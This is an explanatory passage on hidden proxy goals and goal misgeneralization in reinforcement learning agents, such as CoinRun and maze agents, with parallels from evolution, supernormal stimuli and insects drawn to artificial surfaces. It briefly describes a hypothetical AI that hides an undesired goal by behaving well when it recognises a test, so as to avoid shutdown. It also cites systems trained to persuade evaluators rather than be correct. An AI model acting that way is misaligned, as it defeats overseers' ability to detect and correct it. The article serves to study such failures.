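# Hidden Proxy Goals That Show Only After the Environment Changes

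## What is a hidden proxy goal?

A hidden proxy goal is a goal that differs from what a system's training rewarded, or what natural selection favoured, but leads to nearly the same behaviour in the environment where the system was trained or evolved. Observers can't tell the difference there. It shows only when the environment changes so that the two goals call for different actions. Biologists see this in animals whose surroundings have changed faster than their genes. Machine learning researchers see it in programs that learn from examples or trial and error, do well in training, and afterwards do the wrong thing skilfully.

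### CoinRun

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well game-playing programs handle levels they were not trained on. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles, some moving, kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

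Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to find out what such a program learns to aim for. They trained neural networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels of the screen as input. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always next to the wall at the right end of the level. The trained agents (programs that act in an environment) reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved it to random reachable spots, the agents still avoided enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

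The agents still picked up many coins, because a coin often lies in the path of anything that runs to the right. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and measured this. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude program that switched at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The paper attributes the gap of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. The agent also kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents did slightly better than that, so the coin may still have had a small influence on their behavior.

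The agents' behavior could be described as either "run to the right" or "run to the wall", since the coin had always stood beside a wall. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still heading right.

That test also showed that two parts of the agent had learned different things. Its network has two outputs, an actor that picks the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. In the levels with a passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor continued past that spot. So the critic had learned to value the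 wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to value the coin, but this didn't affect the score for 200 million steps.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it far more often in the test, and more randomness helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. The agents were evidently able to learn the intended goal, but the original levels didn't require them to.

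### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues built three more environments, each with a different kind of proxy. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. When the cheese moves only a few squares, going to the corner is still a good strategy.

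In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on location. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Later work suggests that this preference is not a general rule, and that the training task alone is not enough to predict which feature an agent will follow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Screens code yellow as red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. Most of the agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed (the arbitrary starting number of a training run),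 and the researchers attribute the behaviour largely to which channel an agent happened to learn from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used other mazes and objects and found that shape usually outweighed colour.

The last environment contains keys and chests. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. The proxy here was collecting keys, a means to the reward that the agent came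 to pursue for its own sake.

### The terms

*Reward* is the number that the environment returns after an action. In CoinRun, it is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy step by step toward higher reward. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that a system meets in training and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a change, between training and use, in which situations occur or how often they do. In Keys and Chests, only the proportions of keys and chests changed.

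The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to pursue, here the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in the original environment, such as the right-hand end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues define the relation by comparing policies. Put in CoinRun's terms, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ the policy that is best at getting the coin, and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ the policy that is best at reaching the right-hand end. With $\approx$ for "behaves nearly the same as", the definition requires

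$$\text{in training:}\quad \pi \approx \pi_{\text{right}} \ \text{ and } \ \pi \approx \pi_{\text{coin}}$$

$$\text{in new levels:}\quad \pi \approx \pi_{\text{right}} \ \text{ but } \ \pi \not\approx \pi_{\text{coin}}$$

In the training levels, seeking the coin and running to the right produce the same behavior, so the proxy goal is hidden as long as all the evidence comes from those levels. In the new levels, the agent behaves only as if its goal were to run right. A level with the coin in the middle is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy leads to a worse result as judged by the intended goal.

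### Natural selection and fitness

The older examples come from evolution, whose terms need more careful definition. Natural selection occurs when some heritable traits make the individuals that have them more likely to leave offspring, so those traits become more common. *Fitness* is that likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, philosophers of biology widely treat it as a disposition. A fit organism may leave no offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break. An organism also affects the reproduction of its relatives, who share its genes. *The inclusive fitness controversy* reports that the biologist W. D. Hamilton therefore defined *inclusive fitness* as the sum of the effects that an organism's behaviour has on reproductive success, each weighted by relatedness. A popular version counts the offspring that result from help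 twice, once for the helper and once for the recipient. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* shows that this version leads to wrong predictions.

Calling fitness evolution's "intended goal" is a figure of speech, because natural selection has no intentions. When critics accused Darwin of treating selection as an active power, he replied, in the 1861 text of the *Origin of Species* reproduced by Darwin Online, that by Nature he meant only "the aggregate action and product of many natural laws". The parallel with CoinRun still holds because selection, like reward, acts on results. *The Philosophy of Evolutionary Theory* notes that two traits that always occur together must have the same fitness, even if only one of them helps the organism. Similarly, reaching the coin and reaching the wall earned the same points while the two were side by side. Langosco and colleagues also compare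 evolution with training, noting that people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. A taste for sugar is the usual example of such a proxy.

### Incompetence, bad rewards and concealment

A system can also fail in a new environment because it loses its skill there. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah and colleagues describe both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it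 could observe its past rewards. It scored far lower than it would have by standing still or moving at random, which usually scores 0 or 1.

Greater skill makes the second failure worse and can also make the usual remedies ineffective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts how the world responds to actions and one that predicts what is rewarding. A better world model would reduce the system's mistakes, but if the reward model is skewed, it can also make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

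A hidden proxy goal differs from a badly specified reward, which is the designer's fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Those systems earned the reward they were trained on, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on its training reward in the altered levels. Langosco and colleagues use this poor score to tell the two problems apart. In research on reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises, "proxy" means the flawed reward that the system optimises. A proxy goal like the CoinRun agent's can arise even when the reward has no flaws.

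*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. It is sometimes hard to tell which one has occurred. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that it had learned a proxy goal like "be informative" from training that contained few harmful questions. But they left the case open, because OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice.

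The CoinRun result is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system trained with a correct reward remains competent in a new environment but pursues a proxy goal there. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires competence in both the old and new situations, which excludes systems that simply break down. A proxy goal is hidden before misgeneralization occurs, and it stays hidden if the system never encounters a situation that distinguishes it from the intended goal.

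The CoinRun agent's proxy goal was hidden because every training level put the coin and the wall in the same place, not because the agent was concealing it. Shah and colleagues contrast this agent with an imagined system that has an undesired goal and knows that its operators may shut it down if it acts badly. Such a system behaves in training exactly as a well-intentioned one would, so training with a correct reward could produce either. Moving the coin exposes the CoinRun agent at once, but the imagined system takes its judges into account, so it can pass a test it recognises and keep its goal.

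### What "goal" means here

So far, "goal" has described a system's behaviour. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well. They state that the system needs neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the best-fitting goal can change with the environment.

That might seem to let any behaviour count as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues propose a test. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the path that a system follows, and compare two probabilities:

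$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards with prior weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The second is its probability if the system is a "device" that follows some fixed rule $d$ from observation to action, averaged in the same way. Goal misgeneralization requires that the first be larger, on average, while the reward in the new environment is low. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the target used to be, and 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments,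 and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that they never formally define "low" reward.

Brown and Young offer evidence that describing agents as having goals can help predict their behavior. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of which the agents had not encountered in training, and gave each object a single score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held out from the fitting, even though training did not require agents to behave this consistently.

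A goal inferred from a system's behaviour may or may not be represented inside the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* introduces a separate concept, internally represented goals, to address this question. CoinRun shows why the two concepts should be kept separate. The agent's behaviour fits "move right", yet the part of its network that estimates value rates the wall highest, so inspecting that part alone would have led to the wrong prediction of what the agent would do. Langosco and colleagues also don't claim that their agents search through possible actions for the ones that best serve an objective of their own, since a policy can run to the right, past every coin, without such a search.

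## Why can training and selection fail to tell a proxy from the real goal?

Training and natural selection act only on results, so a proxy goal can persist if it rarely leads to worse results than the real goal would, or if the difference is too small for either process to act on.

### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this into mathematical form. They treat an environment as a collection of *levels*, as in CoinRun. A level $\theta$ fixes everything that can vary from one situation to the next, such as the layout of a maze and the position of the cheese. The *expected return* $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in that level when the goal is $R$, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde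 R$ the proxy, both scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between its return and the best return possible in that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. If the cheese lies in the corner of the maze, a mouse that heads for the corner has no regret, so training in that level can't penalize it. In a *C-distinguishing* level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy has regret greater than $C$.

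The definition requires only one such policy because there are often several equally good ways to pursue a proxy. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them. A corner-seeking mouse that takes that route gets the cheese by accident, while one that takes the other route misses it.

Four numbers then describe the move from training to use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
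|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | share of C-distinguishing levels in training | 0.005 |
| $\beta$ | share of C-distinguishing levels in use, larger than $\alpha$ | 0.95 |
| $C$ | shortfall that a proxy-seeking policy can exceed in such a level | 0.8 |
| $\varepsilon$ | how far below the best possible average return training may stop | 0.01 |

All remaining levels are non-distinguishing, so the framework leaves out levels where pursuing the proxy lowers the return on the real goal, but never by more than $C$. Real training runs for a limited time and seldom finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

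### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 concerns the usual aim of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise average return over a fixed set of training levels. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy that counts as approximately optimal in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in use, and falls short of the intended goal there by more than $\beta C$. Writing $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ for the mix of levels in training and in use, this policy $\pi$ satisfies

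$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\beta C$$

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In each distinguishing level, the policy does so in one of the ways that lose more than $C$ in return. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so the average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In use they make up a share $\beta$, and the policy loses more than $C$ in each, so the average loss exceeds $\beta C$.

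With the numbers in the table, one training level in 200 separates the goals. Pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most $0.005\times1=0.005$ in training, which is half the tolerance, but by more than $0.95\times0.8=0.76$ in use. If the best possible average were 1 in both settings, this policy would score at least 0.995 in training and less than 0.24 in use. The policy behaves the same way in any given level in both settings, and only the mix of levels changes.

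A larger share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels would rule this policy out. It loses more than 0.8 in each one, so its average training loss is more than $0.8\alpha$, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.01 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.0125. But a policy that pursues the proxy in only a tenth of the distinguishing levels loses at most a tenth as much and could still pass. Goals can be partly wrong in this way. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice with the cheese in different parts of one maze, mice trained with a higher $\alpha$ did well with more positions, but not always with all of them.

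### When no training level separates the goals

If $\alpha=0$, the proxy-seeking policy is exactly optimal in training, so it passes even with a tolerance of zero. Further training on the same distribution can't help, because there is no loss to correct. The original CoinRun levels had $\alpha=0$. If a few levels do distinguish the proxy from the real goal, further training might help. In the example with $\alpha=0.005$, it might push $\varepsilon$ below 0.004, and the policy would no longer pass.

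*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in all the training conditions. It gives a general proof that if a training procedure may return any agent that is optimal in those conditions, it may return one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere.

One example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, a model that reports whether the code is correct earns the same training score as one that reports what the engineer would think. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, and such code can't appear in training with a reliable label. So a proxy can survive even perfect feedback if the feedback covers only cases people can judge.

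### How rare is too rare?

To see where ordinary training breaks down, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go there. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In a version of Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Their ordinary training method, *domain randomization*, draws new levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

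In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, this method produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent it. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned high proxy returns on distinguishing ones, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task.

A threshold of 10% is surprisingly high, because it means an agent can encounter the situation that exposes its mistake many thousands of times in training and still keep making it. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of levels distinguished the proxy from the real goal, and a mouse that always ran to the corner lost at most about 0.01 of its average return. In CoinRun, however, placing coins randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. There seems to be no single share of such levels that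 is safe for every task.

Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with $\alpha$ at 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the theorem if longer training lowers $\varepsilon$. At smaller values of $\alpha$, even 1.5 billion steps brought little improvement. Methods that search for high-regret levels did better with far less training.

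### What makes a proxy easier to learn

Theorem 1 shows that a proxy-seeking policy can pass, but not whether training will produce one. The policy that pursues the intended goal also passes, and which of the two a system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data about equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theorem.

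Langosco and colleagues likewise argue that a proxy is necessary for goal misgeneralization but not sufficient. They expect networks to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal does, when it relies on features that the network learns more readily for some other reason, or when it is *denser*, meaning that the agent succeeds at it more often. In Keys and Chests, for example, an agent can pick up a key straight away but needs a key to open a chest. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they were trained on a proxy reward instead. If so, a proxy may sometimes make a hard task learnable.

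Cheese on a Dish offers an unusually clean test of inductive bias, because the cheese and the dish play symmetrical roles in the game. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, or channels, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In the main experiments, one channel marked the cheese and six identical channels marked the dish. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the six to one, ordinary training became fairly robust even at low values of $\alpha$. Adding channels for the dish made training much more prone to misgeneralization. The reward and the share of distinguishing levels stayed the same, so the change in the learned goal came from the dish's prominence in the input.

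In image classifiers, which label examples rather than act, the counterpart to a proxy goal is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on an accidental regularity in the training data and fails when that regularity is gone. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which any one of several input features was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks relied on the simplest feature and ignored the rest. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and across different optimisers and activation functions.

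A network can even rely on the less predictive of two features. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so less often but had a stronger signal. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers measured how much more each network relied on it than the ideal classifier would.

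Networks relied more on the less reliable feature when its signal was strong enough. In one set of experiments, this shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the other feature's. Deeper networks relied on it more. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce it. The same effect appeared with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide.

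These networks had evidence in their training data that the shortcut was inferior. How much evidence does it take to change the outcome? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule $p$ then has a total cost of

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. A simple shortcut has a low $L$ and a high $D$. For a more complex but more accurate rule, it is the other way round. Setting the two total costs equal gives the amount of data at which the preferred rule changes:

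$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, a learner of this kind drops the shortcut after 10,000 examples. The rarer the examples on which the shortcut does worse, the smaller the average saving and the more data the learner needs to switch. If the two rules make identical predictions throughout training, as in the case of $\alpha=0$, the saving is zero and the learner never switches.

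Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit gave an easy but unreliable clue. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched from colour to shape had a correlation of 0.976.

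More data didn't always help. Some images also carried watermarks that revealed their source, and combining the source with the other clues predicted the label better than shape alone. Given enough examples, the networks learned to use the watermarks and relied less on shape, the only clue that would still work on images from new sources. The theory assumes cleanly separate features, whereas the networks shifted gradually from one to another. All the experiments used classifiers, so applying the theory to the goals of agents is an extrapolation.

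Sometimes inductive bias hardly favours either candidate goal, and which one an agent learns depends on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line on a black background, then offered them a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. In another experiment, they trained 512 agents to find a white line. Only one agent both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a handful of agents would probably have missed this outcome.

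Earlier training matters too. Brown and Young trained agents to find one object and then retrained many of them to find another. The retrained agents still valued features they had learned to value in the first stage, though less than before, even if the new object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the shared feature more and the new feature less than they would have otherwise.

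Their model of this process gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to get an object's value. Training on an object raises the weights of its features until its value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. If training then switches to a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 1. Training splits the remaining 1 equally between the two features, so "cross" rises to 1.5 and "black" reaches only 0.5. An agent trained on the black cross alone would have given "black" a weight of 1. The earlier preference for crosses leaves less value for "black" to gain, and "red" keeps its weight because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

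The evidence that the order of the stages matters is limited. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed.

### The same problem in natural selection

In evolution, the tolerance comes from chance. Which individuals leave offspring depends partly on luck, so gene variants become more or less common at random. This is called *genetic drift*. Drift is stronger in small populations. As *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* recounts, Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most molecular evolution comes from the drift of neutral mutations. Tomoko Ohta later extended the theory to nearly neutral mutations, mainly slightly harmful ones.

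Ohta's theory compares a variant's *selection coefficient* $s$, the proportion by which it lowers or raises fitness, with the *effective population size* $N_e$. $N_e$ is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. It is typically much lower than the number of individuals in the species, according to *The Case for Junk DNA*. *Molecular Population Genetics* puts the dividing line between drift and selection at $N_e s=1$. Drift dominates below this line, so selection has little effect on a variant whose $s$ is smaller than about $1/N_e$. Some versions of the rule use $1/(2N_e)$, but the difference doesn't affect the argument here.

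The rule can be applied to a proxy goal, although the following is an illustration and not an established result. Suppose that pursuing the proxy costs an animal $s$ in one kind of situation and nothing elsewhere, and that an animal meets this situation with frequency $p$. The average cost is then $p\times s$, and selection barely acts on it when

$$p\times s\ \ll\ \frac{1}{2N_e}$$

If a mistake reduces an animal's fitness by a tenth ($s=0.1$) and only 1 animal in 10,000 ever has the chance to make it ($p=0.0001$), the average loss of fitness is $0.0001\times0.1=0.00001$. In a population with $N_e=10{,}000$, the threshold is $1/(2N_e)=1/20{,}000=0.00005$, which is five times higher. Drift would therefore largely determine whether a variant that avoided the mistake spread or disappeared. If the environment then changed so that every animal faced the situation, the average loss would be 0.1,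 or 2,000 times the threshold. Here $p$ corresponds to $\alpha$, $s$ to the loss in a distinguishing level, and $1/(2N_e)$ to the training tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The outcome also depends on population size, so a large population could lose a proxy that a small one would keep. With $N_e$ at one million, the threshold falls to 0.0000005, and the same rare mistake reduces fitness by 20 times that amount.

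Studies of genes that are active only in some individuals or only at certain times support multiplying $s$ by $p$. *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression*, a paper on social insects, gives the general reasoning. If a gene is active in only some members of a population, selection acts on it directly only in those members, so mildly harmful variants accumulate faster than in genes that every member uses.

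*Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* reports that genes the microbe uses only in the social part of its life cycle varied more between individuals than other genes did, which is an expected sign of weaker selection. To check whether social life itself was the cause, the researchers looked at non-social genes that were inactive at every time point they had measured and were presumably used under other conditions. Those genes also varied more. Several three-letter DNA "words", or codons, can stand for the same protein building block, and selection slightly favours some of them. *Inferring Adaptive Codon Preference to Understand Sources of Selection* reports that the social genes used the favoured codons less, as expected of genes that are not used in most generations.

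However, the simple product leaves out side effects. Most genes influence more than one trait, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* describes a model in which pleiotropy matters most for rarely expressed traits, because selection on a gene's other effects can preserve a trait that would otherwise decay. Side effects could work for or against a proxy goal. Suppose that avoiding the rare mistake in the example required sharper senses, which lowered every animal's fitness by 0.0001. That is ten times the average loss from the mistake, so selection would favour animals that kept the proxy.

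The threshold is also only a rough guide to real species. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* compared effective population size with a common measure of how well selection removes slightly harmful mutations. The two were not significantly related across all the species together. The expected pattern of weaker selection in smaller populations appeared only after the researchers accounted for whether a species reproduces sexually.

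If a situation never arises in the environment where a species evolved, $p$ is zero. The average harm from handling it badly is then also zero, however large the population and however serious the mistake would be.

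## What do supernormal stimuli and the taste for sugar show?

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen used plaster eggs to put birds in a situation that never arose while their species were evolving. Most of the birds he tested preferred dummies that were larger, more boldly marked or more strongly coloured than their own eggs. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey specks chose to sit on a bright blue dummy with black dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off. Tinbergen called such an object a *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated or artificial cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

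In a bird's own nest, the look of an egg used to be a cue for offspring that needed warmth. Painted plaster eggs had the look without the offspring. A preference for bigger eggs could persist in the wild because it did almost no harm there, since no songbird lays an egg too big to sit on. Leaving aside cuckoos and other birds that lay in strangers' nests, a bird that always preferred the bigger egg would have raised the same chicks as one that preferred eggs of exactly the right size.

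Later work narrowed down which features of an egg gulls respond to. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, made about two hundred fake eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, and put them in place of real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen, the gulls responded to size and shape and took little notice of spots or colour. *L’univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* describes how Baerends and R. H. Drent studied herring gulls over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, using more precise methods than Tinbergen's.

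The classic results needed such checks. *Tinbergen revisited* reports that in the original data from another of Tinbergen's experiments, herring gull chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch on its beak than at one with a red patch. Biologists often cite this experiment as evidence that chicks prefer a red patch on a parent's beak. Tinbergen later attributed the stronger response to black to a flaw in his method.

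### Beetles on bottles

In 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle by a road in Western Australia, trying to mate with a beer bottle. The bottle was a "stubbie", squat and golden brown, with small bumps near the base. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that they then laid four stubbies on open ground, and within 30 minutes two of them had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. One male they found held on while ants bit its genitals. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*.

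Female jewel beetles are brown, dimpled and larger than the males. They can't fly, so the males search for them from the air. A big, shiny, bumpy brown object on the ground used to be a reliable sign of a mate. It stopped being one when glassmakers produced bottles with the same features, larger than any real beetle.

Accounts of what happened next differ. KUNC reports that brewers removed the bumps after learning that the bottles were harming the beetle population. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, treats the brewery's concern for the beetles as a rumour and says the bottles posed little threat to the species because vast areas of bush had no bottles. Scientific American reported that nobody had studied the effect on the population.

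Either way, the males' preference apparently stayed the same when the bottles changed. Mitchell reports that rangers in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety gear, which may reflect light much as a female's wing cases do. These may not have been the same species, because Mitchell gives a different name from the usual one. Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, notes that biologists still debate how to classify the beetles that Gwynne and Rentz studied.

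### Mayflies on asphalt

Female mayflies normally lay their eggs on water. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) reports that six species swarmed and mated above a road beside a Hungarian mountain creek and laid their eggs on it. A female's egg packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and every egg laid on asphalt dies. Earlier suggestions that mayflies use roads as landmarks for swarming, or that wet roads shine like water, did not explain why they laid eggs on dry asphalt.

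The researchers suspected that polarised light was the cause. Sunlight vibrates in all directions across its path, but after it reflects off a smooth, dark surface at a shallow angle, much of it vibrates horizontally. Water was long the main source of this horizontally polarised light on land, so the light was a reliable sign of a place to lay eggs. Asphalt, plastic and glass now reflect the same kind of light where there is no water.

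To test this, the team laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a patch 10 centimetres square in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil, so shininess alone didn't attract them. Darkness alone didn't either, since in five counts with another species, 241 landed on the black plastic and 1 on matt black cloth. The sheets were equally warm, so temperature couldn't explain the choice. Only the black plastic was both dark and smooth, the combination that polarises reflected light most strongly.

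Some insects are more attracted to artificial surfaces than to anything in nature. Natural water polarises roughly 30% to 80% of the light it reflects, while solar panels, cars, glass buildings and asphalt commonly polarise 95% to 100%. In *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018) set out trays of oil beside five tributaries of the Hudson River, in five shades that polarised 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and 99% of the reflected light. The trays caught 6,720 aquatic flies, enough to analyse seven families. All seven responded most strongly to the two darkest shades, which polarised more light than natural water does. However, two families avoided the most polarising tray when it stood 10 metres from the river.

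The researchers think the preference is a by-product of selection within the natural range of polarisation. Land polarises less light than water does, so a fly that preferred stronger polarisation would have found water. Since almost nothing on land exceeded 80%, there was no selection for an upper limit on the preference.

### Why some species are fooled and others are not

Biologists often analyse these mistakes with *signal detection theory*, which describes how best to act on an uncertain cue. Suppose an animal sees an object with appearance $x$. If it responds, it gains $B$ when the object is the real thing and loses $C$ when it is something else. If it does nothing, it neither gains nor loses. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that an object that looks like $x$ is the real thing. Responding pays on average when

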